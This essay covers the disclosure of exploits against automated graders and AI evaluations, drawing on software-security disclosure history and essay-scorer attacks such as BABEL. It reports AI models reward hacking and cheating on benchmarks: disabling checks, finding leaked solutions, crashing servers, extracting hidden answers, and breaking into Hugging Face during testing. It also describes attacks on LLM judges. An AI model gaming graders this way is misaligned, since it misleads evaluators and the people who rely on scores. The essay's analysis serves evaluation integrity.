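# Publishing attacks on automated graders and AI evaluations

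## Automated graders, who games them, and what a published attack reveals

An automated grader is a program that scores work without a human reading it. Schools use them on essays. AI companies use them on computer code, chatbot answers and most of what their models produce, because there is too much for people to mark. These programs measure something easier to compute than the quality their users care about, so there is usually some way to score well without doing the work. Researchers keep finding such methods, which are called exploits. Whoever finds one has to decide how much of it to publish. A detailed paper helps the maintainers (the people who run the grader and can change it) and warns everyone who relies on the scores. It may also show people, and by now AI models, how to score well without doing good work.

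### Four kinds of grader

Test suites grade computer code. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how this works in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a grader attached). The model receives a real bug report or change request from an open-source project and writes a patch, a small edit to the project's code. The project's own tests then run on the result. Each task passes or fails, and the benchmark score is the share that pass. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that can run commands and sometimes search the internet while they work. Testing agents is closer to real use, but it also gives the model many more ways to pass, some of which the designers never thought of.

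An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares the answers of other models or people. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define it as a function:

R = P<sub>θ</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>, C)

Here X<sub>n</sub> stands for the n pieces of work under review, C for the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps some marked examples), θ for the language model's parameters, and R for the verdict. With one piece of work the judge gives a score or a label, with two it picks the better one, and with more it ranks them. The formula separates the work from the instructions, but in practice a language model reads both as text, which is one reason features of the work unrelated to the criteria can change the verdict.

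The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models, built a judge of this kind to look for cheating in its own test records. According to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer model receives a rubric with examples, the full transcript of a test run, and information about the task, including the intended solution. It returns a score for each type of cheating that applies, with a confidence from 1 to 10 and a justification. CAISI averages the confidence across several reviewers and reports the cases where the mean reaches 5.

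Reward models are used during training, where outsiders rarely see them. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. A second model is then trained to produce answers with high scores, so small errors in the reward model can grow into habits in the second model. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, recounts a harmless case. OpenAI had made a reward model to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The chatbot learned to mention them, its outputs were used to train later models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins.

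Essay scorers are programs that mark students' essays, usually on the scale that human markers use, because developers fit them to essays that people have already marked. Schools use the marks for practice and feedback. Some testing organisations count them towards exam results, often alongside a human marker's.

Test suites and LLM judges also supply the scores for leaderboards, public tables that rank AI models. (Some leaderboards rank by visitors' votes instead.) A leaderboard adds no measurement of its own, but it turns small differences in score into differences in rank, and companies cite rank in launch announcements.

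### Who wants the score

A gamer, here, is anyone or anything that seeks a score without the quality it is meant to measure. Companies that sell AI models have the clearest commercial reason to do this. Ganhotra describes how AI labs put coding scores in their release notes, the trade press repeats them as proof that a model is ready for business use, and buyers choose by them. A survey of 100 chief information officers that Ganhotra cites found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. This is evidence of motive, not evidence that any company has deliberately gamed a grader, and a lab can gain from a flawed benchmark without having exploited it.

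Students want good marks, and their exploit may be just a way of writing that a program scores too highly. Researchers want their papers accepted. Al Masoud and colleagues list AI-assisted review among the uses of LLM judges, and when a reviewer gives a manuscript to a language model, the researcher has a reason to write for an automated grader.

AI models are the newest group to game automated graders, and probably the most persistent. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and strengthening whatever led to high scores. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that models sometimes find behaviours that score highly without solving the task in the intended way, which researchers call reward hacking. A model can do this without any wish to deceive. Rogero's early examples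 include a simulated boat that circled to collect bonus points and never finished its race. But the same process strengthens cheating whenever cheating raises the score, and current models cheat with far more skill.

How often models cheat depends heavily on the model and the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat at least some of the time on its cybersecurity tasks, with no clear trend as models grew more capable. AISI suspects that training methods account for much of the difference between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs agents through 25 scenarios built from ordinary tasks, gives November 2026 rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Rare cases can still be serious. In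 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, during safety testing, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Rogero interprets the break-in as an apparent attempt to cheat on the tests.

### Why an unintended solution spoils the measurement

Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up CAISI's search for cheating in December 2025, say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task actually works, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement." They set aside the question of honesty, including whether the model knew it was breaking a rule.

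People run evaluations to decide something, such as whether a model can fix bugs in their software. A score on 500 test bugs helps with that decision only if success on the test goes with success on bugs elsewhere, a property methodologists call external validity. A model that finds the finished fix online, or disables the check instead of repairing the code, gets the same pass as a model that did the repair. That pass doesn't show whether the model can fix the next bug, which has no finished fix to find. This is true even if the model misread the instructions, nobody had written the rule down, or the model had no concept of a rule at all. NIST's background chapter to the same account therefore focuses on the evaluator's intent and leaves out the model's. It adds that when some models use a loophole and others keep to the spirit of the task, the ranking unfairly penalises the second group.

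CAISI sorts its cases into two types. In solution contamination, the model gets hold of information that gives the answer away. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the scoring itself. The rates in its logs were low for the most part:

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of logs with a success due to cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
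| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on known software flaws) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

On CVE-Bench the models had crashed the target server instead of using the flaw that the task was about.

Later work suggests that such low figures were specific to the models and conditions CAISI examined. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. About 15% of runs therefore passed by cheating, compared with the 0.3% CAISI found on Cybench. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a worse problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model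 completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when they were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR declined to treat any of the three as a robust measurement.

The weakness in CAISI's argument is that someone has to say what the evaluator intended, and evaluators do not always know until they see a case. CAISI acknowledges this in NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Its instructions for Cybench had never told models not to look up published answers, and those for CVE-Bench had forbidden some research that its own staff considered reasonable. Still, judging cheating by the model's intent looks harder. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they said it was wrong less than half the time, and AISI could not rule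 out honest misunderstanding. Rewriting an unclear rule is easier than establishing what a model meant, and a buyer who wants to know whether the model can fix bugs does not need to know what it meant.

This matters for publication because a flaw in a grader harms the readers of its scores as soon as anyone uses the flaw, knowingly or not, and those readers cannot correct for it unless they know about it.

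### What each level of detail gives away

A publication about such a flaw can reveal different amounts of detail, which the table lists from least to most. Each level normally includes the ones above it, although authors sometimes report measured effects without naming the system.

| What the publication contains | What a maintainer gains | What a scientist gains | What a gamer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
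| That a flaw exists | A reason to look, but no place to start | A reason for doubt, with nothing to check | A hint that trying may pay |
| Its general class | A shorter list of places to search | A hypothesis to test on other graders | A direction |
| The affected system | Certainty that the problem is theirs | Knowledge of which scores to doubt | A target |
| Measured effects | A sense of urgency or its absence | A size for the error, taken on trust | An idea of whether the effort is worth it |
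| One worked example | A case to reproduce and to test a fix on | Proof that the flaw is real in one case | Something to copy |
| Running code | A test to repeat after every change | The means to repeat the whole measurement | The result without the skill |
| A tool that finds new exploits | A way to search the grader before release | A common yardstick for many graders | Fresh exploits after each fix |

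Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, classify the hazards of research by the kind of misuser each one helps. They were writing about faked audio, video and text, but their categories can also help interpret the last column of the table. An attention hazard points people to an idea they had not considered. A data hazard supplies detailed information, which helps people who have some technical ability but lack first-rate researchers. A product hazard is usable software, which helps people with little skill or only a weak motive. The top rows of the table are mostly attention hazards, the worked example is a data hazard, and the last two rows are product hazards.

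In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone could assume that turning a described technique into a working one took scarce engineering talent, which they saw as a real limit on misuse. Coding agents now do much of that engineering. For simple exploits, at least, a good description may therefore be nearly as useful to a gamer as the code, so withholding only the code may do less to prevent misuse than it seems.

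A tool that finds new exploits, the last row of the table, may be what a maintainer needs most, even though it sounds like the most dangerous thing to release. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) presents an automated framework that tries 15 attack methods on LLM judges. Its developers ran it on a judge used commercially on a platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, found previously unreported flaws, and reported them to the platform's team.

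### Uplift, and the conflict over detail

How much harm a given level does depends on what gamers could already do. Uplift is what a publication adds to what a gamer could achieve without it. The same paper can give one reader a large uplift and another none. A student with no technical training may gain a good deal from a single worked example, while an AI lab with its own research staff would probably have found the flaw if it had looked. During METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described an expected answer, and it needed no paper to do so. Published descriptions may still affect models through their training data.

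Uplift also changes with time. It falls to almost nothing once a maintainer has fixed the flaw everywhere, and it shrinks if others were about to find the same thing. But Ovadya and Whittlestone describe an "access ratchet", in which a technique is hard to take back once it has become easy to use and proved useful to misusers. They also warn that separate pieces of research, each innocent, can combine into something harmful. An author who estimates the uplift of one paper alone may therefore underestimate it.

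The benefits are just as uneven and tend to depend on the same details. When a publication reports measured effects without the means to check them, readers have to take the results on trust. Ganhotra gives an example from OpenAI, which announced in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks in the public part of one coding benchmark were broken, but did not release its labels for the individual tasks. Outsiders could lower their trust in the benchmark as a whole, but they could not use OpenAI's findings to recalculate any model's score on the sound tasks. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents readers from judging whether its scenarios measure what they should.

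Openness helped in at least one of CAISI's examples. The maintainers of SWE-bench host logs of the runs behind their leaderboard. After users discovered that agents could find later versions of the code they were supposed to fix, other people checked the logs to see how much this had affected the rankings. The same NIST chapter praises this practice but advises benchmark developers to consider sharing written solutions only on request, because the solutions may end up in training data or within reach of a model during a test. Those solutions also made CAISI's own cheating detector more reliable, which shows how the details people need to check a finding can often help them exploit it too.

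Secrecy has another drawback, which Ovadya and Whittlestone noticed in their own field. Keeping quiet about a misuse reduces the attention hazard, but public concern may push a company to pay for a defence. The same is true for maintainers of graders, and some benchmarks have no paid maintainer at all. A private report, the usual first step in software security, can give a maintainer every level in the table while the public sees none of it. In the meantime, it doesn't help people who rely on the flawed score to choose a model, mark a class or cite a result.

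## What software security learned about publishing flaws

People argued about publishing the weaknesses of locks and ciphers long before machines graded essays. Software security researchers took up the argument, wrote rules for publishing flaws, and have spent more than twenty years testing the assumptions behind those rules. A researcher who finds an exploit in a grader can use much of this work, though parts of it depend on conditions that many graders don't meet.

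### From lock-picking to the 90-day deadline

At the Great Exhibition in London in 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked a Chubb "detector" lock, which the public thought secure, in under half an hour. He then opened a Bramah lock in about 51 hours of work over sixteen days. Its makers had long offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Charles Tomlinson, who edited a treatise on locks in 1853 using Hobbs's material, defended discussing such methods openly, which many people thought irresponsible. He argued that thieves already knew more about picking than the book could teach them, so silence mainly kept honest buyers from learning which locks were weak.

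In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy obtains a full description of it. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can replace a key much faster than a whole cipher. This is advice for designers, and it doesn't settle whether someone who finds a flaw in a system already in use should publish it immediately.

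In the 1990s, computer security split over whether to publish flaws before they were fixed. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which the US government set up after a worm disrupted the internet in 1988, took reports privately and usually warned the public once a fix was ready. Its critics complained that vendors, the companies and projects responsible for the software, left reports unanswered for months. From 1993 the mailing list Bugtraq gave them an alternative. Many of its members practised full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw in detail at once, whether or not anyone has fixed it. According to Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, supporters said instant publication pushed vendors to release patches early, while opponents said it left users defenceless. Some postings did include working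 exploit code.

In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a compromise policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available. This is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. The time between the private report and publication is called the embargo. Without a deadline, a maintainer can prolong the embargo indefinitely by doing nothing.

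Google's Project Zero made a longer deadline of 90 days famous. Google created the team in 2014 to look for unknown flaws in widely used software, according to Security Magazine. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and then published it. It soon exposed flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time. After the controversy, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. From 2020 the team by default waited the full 90 days even when a fix came early. It wanted patches to be thorough as well as fast, and it wanted customers to install them, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. In 2021 it added 30 days for installation, which ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* calls a "cushion"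 for businesses.

Under Google Project Zero's current *90+30 policy*, if a vendor releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes the details 30 days later, on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes then, unless the vendor has asked for the grace period. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

In its most recent change, which began as a trial in July 2025, the team announces the vendor, the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025), announcing the trial for Project Zero, explained that many flaws remain open for users long after the original vendor has fixed them, because other companies build that vendor's code into their products and are slow to adopt the fix. Early notice should help those companies. Willis expected more public attention to unfixed bugs but denied that the notices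 would help attackers, since technical details stay private until the deadline. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about the change. The team was still giving early notice in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed new reports to Apple with deadlines in January 2027.

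With this change, Project Zero treats warning people about a flaw and explaining it as separate decisions with separate dates. For graders, that separation may be more useful than the 90-day deadline.

### What publication does to fixes and to attacks

Project Zero credits its 90-day deadline with faster patching. Security Magazine reported that by early 2020, vendors were meeting the deadline for 97.7% of the flaws the team reported. This figure is the team's own count and has no comparison group, so it can't show how fast vendors would have patched without a deadline.

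Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared published and unpublished flaws using records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. They estimated that publishing an unpatched flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies, and vendors responded faster to severe flaws.

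However, a plot of the same research group's raw data in The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, appears to contradict the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The plot shows how long flaws went without a patch, but it mixes serious flaws with trivial ones. If finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, vendors will patch those flaws quickly for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The regression tries to correct for such differences, so it deserves more weight, provided it accounts for the right ones.

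Attackers also see published flaws. In a 2006 study, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used 14 honeypots, computers connected to the internet with no legitimate purpose, so traffic matching a known attack pattern was almost certainly an attack. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts on each during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks. Publishing a flaw that had no patch raised attacks by 0.74 per computer per day, compared with flaws that stayed secret over the same time. Releasing a patch for an already public flaw lowered them by 0.48.

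The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. More than all of the 0.74 comes from the first three of eight period-to-period comparisons, each with a standard error of about 2, and one of the study's own regressions puts the effect at only 0.11. A finding about timing may be more instructive. The first attack came after 40 days on average when a flaw was published without a patch, and after 16 when it was published with one. Arora and colleagues conclude that attackers learn from the patch itself, which shows what the vendor changed. A fix therefore reveals part of the flaw even when nobody writes a paper about it.

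The amount of detail matters too. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a later study, compares full disclosure of flaws with limited disclosure. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, spread attacks faster and hit a larger share of possible targets. The total number of attacks did not change, according to a course summary from Temple University, because attackers used the flaws more heavily at first and then moved on sooner. Whether that is better or worse for users depends on how quickly they can protect themselves.

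These results favour giving vendors a deadline over permanent secrecy or instant publication. Arora, Telang and Hao Xu reached the same conclusion in a 2004 theoretical model, which the honeypot study summarises. In the model, a well-chosen deadline is better for society than either extreme because it makes the vendor hurry but leaves it time to produce a patch.

### Rescorla's argument against looking

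All of this assumes that someone has found the flaw and that finding it was worthwhile. The security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned the second assumption in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005).

Rescorla compares two possible histories of the same flaw. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds it, the vendor releases a patch, and attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement and attack users who have not installed the patch. In the second, the researcher never looks. Perhaps nobody finds the flaw before the software becomes obsolete. Or an attacker may find it first and use it quietly against a few targets until somebody notices. The vendor then releases a patch, and attacks on unpatched users follow as in the first history.

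Let C<sub>pub</sub> be the harm done in the public phase, C<sub>priv</sub> the harm done in the quiet phase before it, and r the probability that an attacker would have found the flaw during the life of the software. Finding and announcing it costs C<sub>pub</sub>. Leaving it alone costs r(C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) on average. Finding it pays only if

r > C<sub>pub</sub> / (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>)

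If the two phases do equal harm, r has to exceed one half. When users are slow to install patches, C<sub>pub</sub> is larger and finding flaws is harder to justify. Rescorla had shown in earlier work that many users were slow to install them.

Finding flaws could still be worthwhile if it removed enough of them to make the software measurably safer. Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate of new discoveries in several operating systems and saw no clear sign of one.

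Andy Ozment replied on both points. In Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, Ozment found that just under 8% of flaws had more than one credited discoverer, even though the bulletins could only record duplicates reported before the patch. Later, Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that discoveries of old flaws in the operating system OpenBSD declined over time, so at least one careful project was using up its supply of flaws. Another reply is that Rescorla's comparison assumes publication doesn't change how vendors behave. Telang and Sunil Wattal found that software companies lose market value when a flaw in their products becomes public, which gives them a reason to write safer code.

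I find no knock-out in either direction here, and most of the dispute comes down to r.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Rediscovery means that someone else independently finds the same flaw. In a well-known case, two teams found the Heartbleed bug within days of each other in 2014, after it had gone unnoticed for years in a program that protected much of the web's traffic. In 2017, two groups published rival estimates of how often rediscovery happens.

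*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, draws on rare access to 207 exploits that a private group had built for flaws unknown to the vendors. It checks which of those flaws someone else had since made public. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) uses bug records from Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL to count how many serious flaws a second party had reported before the fix came out.

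| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 207, held for use by one private group | 2,679, reported to four software projects |
| Years | 2002–2016 | 2009–2017 |
| What counts as rediscovery | Someone else makes the flaw public | A second party reports it before the fix |
| Rate after about 90 days | 0.87% (median) | Chrome 9.5%, Android 20.2% |
| Rate after a year | 5.76% (median) | Chrome 10.2%, Android 21.9% |

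Herr and colleagues put the rate at 12.7% over the whole dataset. Their first version, a few months earlier, gave 15% to 20% a year. They lowered the estimate after finding that some of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

Much of the gap comes from what each group was counting. Skilled exploit developers keep flaws that others are unlikely to notice, while companies that pay for bug reports attract many people to the same code at the same time. Both methods also miss rediscoveries by attackers who keep quiet, so both estimates are probably too low.

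The 5.76% annual figure that most people quote from RAND is also less than half of what another RAND estimate implies. Ablon and Bogart estimate that a flaw survives 6.9 years on average, using a model in which the risk of discovery is constant. Under that model, the chance of discovery in a year is 1 − e<sup>−1/6.9</sup>, or about 13.5%. The two figures use different subsets of the exploits, and the lower one is a median across yearly windows, but a reader who knows only the lower one will think the data more reassuring than they are. Flashpoint, a security company, objected that nobody outside RAND could check the data. It built its own list from Microsoft's credits, in which one flaw had nine discoverers, to show how strongly the choice of dataset affects the answer.

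### A worked example: the risk in an embargo

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that a researcher reports a flaw privately and agrees to stay silent for T days, and that the probability of someone else finding it within a year is p. The chance that nobody finds it in a year is 1 − p. If the risk is the same every day, the chance that nobody finds it in T days is (1 − p)<sup>T/365</sup>, so the chance of rediscovery during the embargo is

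1 − (1 − p)<sup>T/365</sup>

| Yearly probability p | 45 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's yearly figure) | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 13.5% (implied by RAND's 6.9 years) | 1.8% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| 20% (near the Android figure) | 2.7% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 8.2% | 15.7% | 29.0% |

In the first three rows, a 90-day embargo appears to carry little risk. But the formula assumes that the risk is constant, that other searchers work independently, that the report does not leak, and that an average p applies to the particular flaw.

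The data from Herr and colleagues do not fit the assumption of constant risk. With Android's yearly rate of 21.9%, the formula predicts 5.9% after 90 days, but the observed rate after three months was 20.2%. For Chrome it predicts 2.6%, and the observed rate was 9.5%. More than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because the records omit rediscoveries made after a patch is out. The early figures are still direct observations, and they suggest that a flaw someone has just found is unusually likely to be found again soon. That would make sense if people use the same new tools or follow the same research trends. The table therefore probably understates the risk for a fresh discovery.

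AI should raise p further. Flaws survive partly because searching for them takes skilled people's time, and AI reduces how much of that time is needed. Google already runs Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for flaws, and Willis extended the 2025 notice policy to its findings. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

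Heldt and colleagues also tested AI agents on flaws whose solutions had never been public, so that the agents could not recall an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 at exploiting them. Agents using the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 averaged 0.59 and 0.52, so the ability is not confined to one company. The experiment measured exploitation of flaws that the researchers had chosen, so it gives little direct evidence of how often two searchers would find the same one. Still, p seems unlikely to stay at its 2017 level when many more people can search. People who run the same model on the same code are also not independent searchers, and a new model's release may lead many of them to the same flaw in the same week.

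A higher p is a reason for shorter embargoes. But Heldt and colleagues also found that agents scored lower at repair than at attack in three of their five software environments. Defenders stopped the original exploit in 524 test intervals, but another exploit still worked in 92 of them. Maintainers who rush to meet a short deadline may produce a bad fix.

### When secrecy helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire proposed a general way to think about such choices, based on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Open-source programmers assume that it helps defenders a lot and attackers little, so they publish. Military planners assume the reverse, so they keep the information secret. When disclosure would help both sides a great deal, Swire suggests sharing the information only with selected defenders. When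 it would help neither side much, disclosure does little harm.

Which assumption is right depends largely on how many times attackers can try. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but it won't catch the tenth if earlier ones survived and warned the others. In Swire's model, secrecy is less useful when attacks are more numerous, when attackers learn more from each attempt and when they share more with one another. It is more useful when the defender can keep changing the defence. Secrecy protects software less well than it protects a military position because attackers can usually probe software as often as they like, at little risk.

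In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, asked whether AI researchers should adopt the practices of software security. They weighed how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers less if they would have acquired the knowledge anyway or are unable to use it. It helps defenders more if it draws more effort into finding a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to spread.

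Software does well on the last two points. A vendor can often write a patch in weeks and send it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI have no such remedy, because they exploit people and institutions. If a paper explains how to produce convincing fake text, no patch can stop readers from being fooled. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn AI researchers against assuming that openness favours defence just because it often does in software.

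Under this argument, whether to publish depends on whether a fix is available, so secrecy isn't the default. Some graders are much easier to fix than others. A faulty test in a coding benchmark is ordinary software that someone can correct in an afternoon. A language model's preference for a certain kind of answer is spread through its parameters, so retraining may reduce it without removing it.

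### What carries over to graders

A private report with a firm deadline makes sense wherever somebody runs the grader and can change it. Project Zero's practice of warning about a flaw before explaining it also makes sense there. A maintainer could announce within a week that a benchmark's scores are in doubt, then publish the attack method after the fix. The early warning would give readers most of what they need.

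Kerckhoffs's advice also applies to graders. Designers should expect people trying to game a grader to learn how it works, and should keep secret only what can be easily replaced, such as a fresh set of test questions.

Swire's point about repeated attempts applies especially to graders that developers use in training. Reinforcement learning is in effect an automatic search for exploits, so an embargo does little to keep a model in training from finding them. Secrecy works better for an exam that each candidate takes once, with no chance to experiment. Human researchers also find the same flaws independently, as three teams did with a weakness in the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena.

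Other parts of the software model fit poorly because many benchmarks have no vendor. The people who built them may have been students who have since moved on, and there is no share price to protect, so a disclosure deadline puts no pressure on anyone. A private report may then only delay the public warning, unless one of the newer reporting systems for AI flaws accepts it.

There may be no patch either, and patching a benchmark creates a problem that patching software rarely does. Once a maintainer changes how the benchmark scores answers, new results can't be compared with old ones until someone reruns the old models, some of which may no longer be available. People who have downloaded the benchmark may also keep using the faulty copy, much like the companies Willis wants to reach.

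A patched browser flaw stops mattering to users once they update, but fixing a grader doesn't correct the papers, purchasing decisions and exam results that already rely on its scores. A warning therefore remains useful after the fix, and an embargo gives people more time to cite bad scores. However, readers of scores can protect themselves without a patch. As soon as they learn that a flaw exists, they can discount the score or look for other evidence, and they usually don't need the exploit to do so. A finder who withholds the exploit does have to persuade them that the flaw is real, and cryptographic proofs can partly solve that problem.

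Finally, Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone is weaker for graders. It depends on an undiscovered flaw being harmless, which is roughly true of a security flaw in a browser, but a flaw in a grader can distort scores before anyone notices it.

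## Essay-scoring programs and the students who fooled them

Essay scorers have faced public attack for longer than most automated graders. The best-documented case is e-rater, which belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit that runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate schools. E-rater measures features that tend to go with good writing, such as a wide vocabulary and few grammatical errors, and adds them up:

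score = w<sub>0</sub> + w<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>f<sub>n</sub>

Each f is a measured feature and each w is its weight. ETS chooses the weights that best reproduce human readers' marks. In the early versions, no feature measured whether an essay made sense. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares this way of scoring to judging how well read people are by the books on their shelves, when a decorator can buy books by the foot.

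### ETS invites people to fool its program

ETS looked for this weakness years before it used e-rater on the GRE. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues recruited 27 people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS assessment specialists, to trick the program. The writers received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it searched for. They tried to write two essays on each of two topics, one that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower. Two trained readers also scored the essays without knowing what each writer intended.

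*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports the results. The writers submitted 63 essays. They expected e-rater to overrate 30 of them, and it overrated 26 (87%), including 20 by at least a point on a six-point scale. They expected it to underrate 24, and it underrated only 10 (42%). They made no prediction for the other nine. Overall, their predictions were right for 36 of 54 essays. Repeating the same paragraphs was the crudest method and worked best. Some of the smaller differences between e-rater's scores and the human scores may mean little, since the two human readers gave identical scores only 52% of the time.

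These figures don't show how often e-rater misjudges ordinary essays. A later ETS study in the same collection, which used a newer version of the program, suggests that on those it did well:

| Correlation of marks | Essays written to fool e-rater (2001) | Ordinary GRE opinion essays (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Between two human readers | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Between a human reader and e-rater | 0.42 and 0.37 | 0.79 |

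An automated grader can agree with human graders as closely as they agree with each other and still fail badly when someone tries to fool it. Essay-scoring programs are usually judged by their average agreement with human graders on honest work, which can't reveal this weakness.

ETS published the results because it wanted testing professionals and score users to accept automated scoring, and its researchers thought sceptics should examine the program first. They warned in the abstract that e-rater might fail as the only scorer in an important exam. Publication posed little risk to the GRE at that point because ETS did not start using e-rater on the test until 2008, which left seven years for repairs. Few outside researchers can time publication this way. Later versions of e-rater send essays with heavy repetition straight to a human reader.

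### A generator of meaningless essays

Defenders of essay scorers argued, in response to such experiments, that expert writers could fool the machines but students could not. Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), decided to test this claim with a computer program that couldn't understand what it wrote. In 2014 he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. Given up to three keywords, it produces several hundred words of mostly grammatical nonsense with an impressive vocabulary. The team met once a week and finished in four weeks, basing the design largely on ETS's published description of e-rater's features.

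The nonsense scored well on all four scoring programs the team could access. They accessed e-rater by paying for practice GRE tests on a website. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman lists the scores of 38 essays. Sixteen received the top mark of 6, 18 received a 5 and four received a 4, for an average of 5.3. Another essay got zero for being too long.

Perelman published these results, put the generator online and demonstrated it to journalists. Education Week (2014) describes an interview that year in which he let the interviewer choose the topic and then submitted BABEL's essay for grading. Such a demonstration persuades people who would never read a technical report, because anyone can see that the essay is gibberish.

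Under Ovadya and Whittlestone's classification, BABEL is a product hazard because it is usable software that needs no skill. Yet it barely helps anyone cheat in an exam hall, because nobody can run it there. It is harder to tell whether students could memorize the same style. ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words. Since the ETS experiment tested only small changes and BABEL relies on a method students can't use in an exam, neither shows how much a well-coached student could gain.

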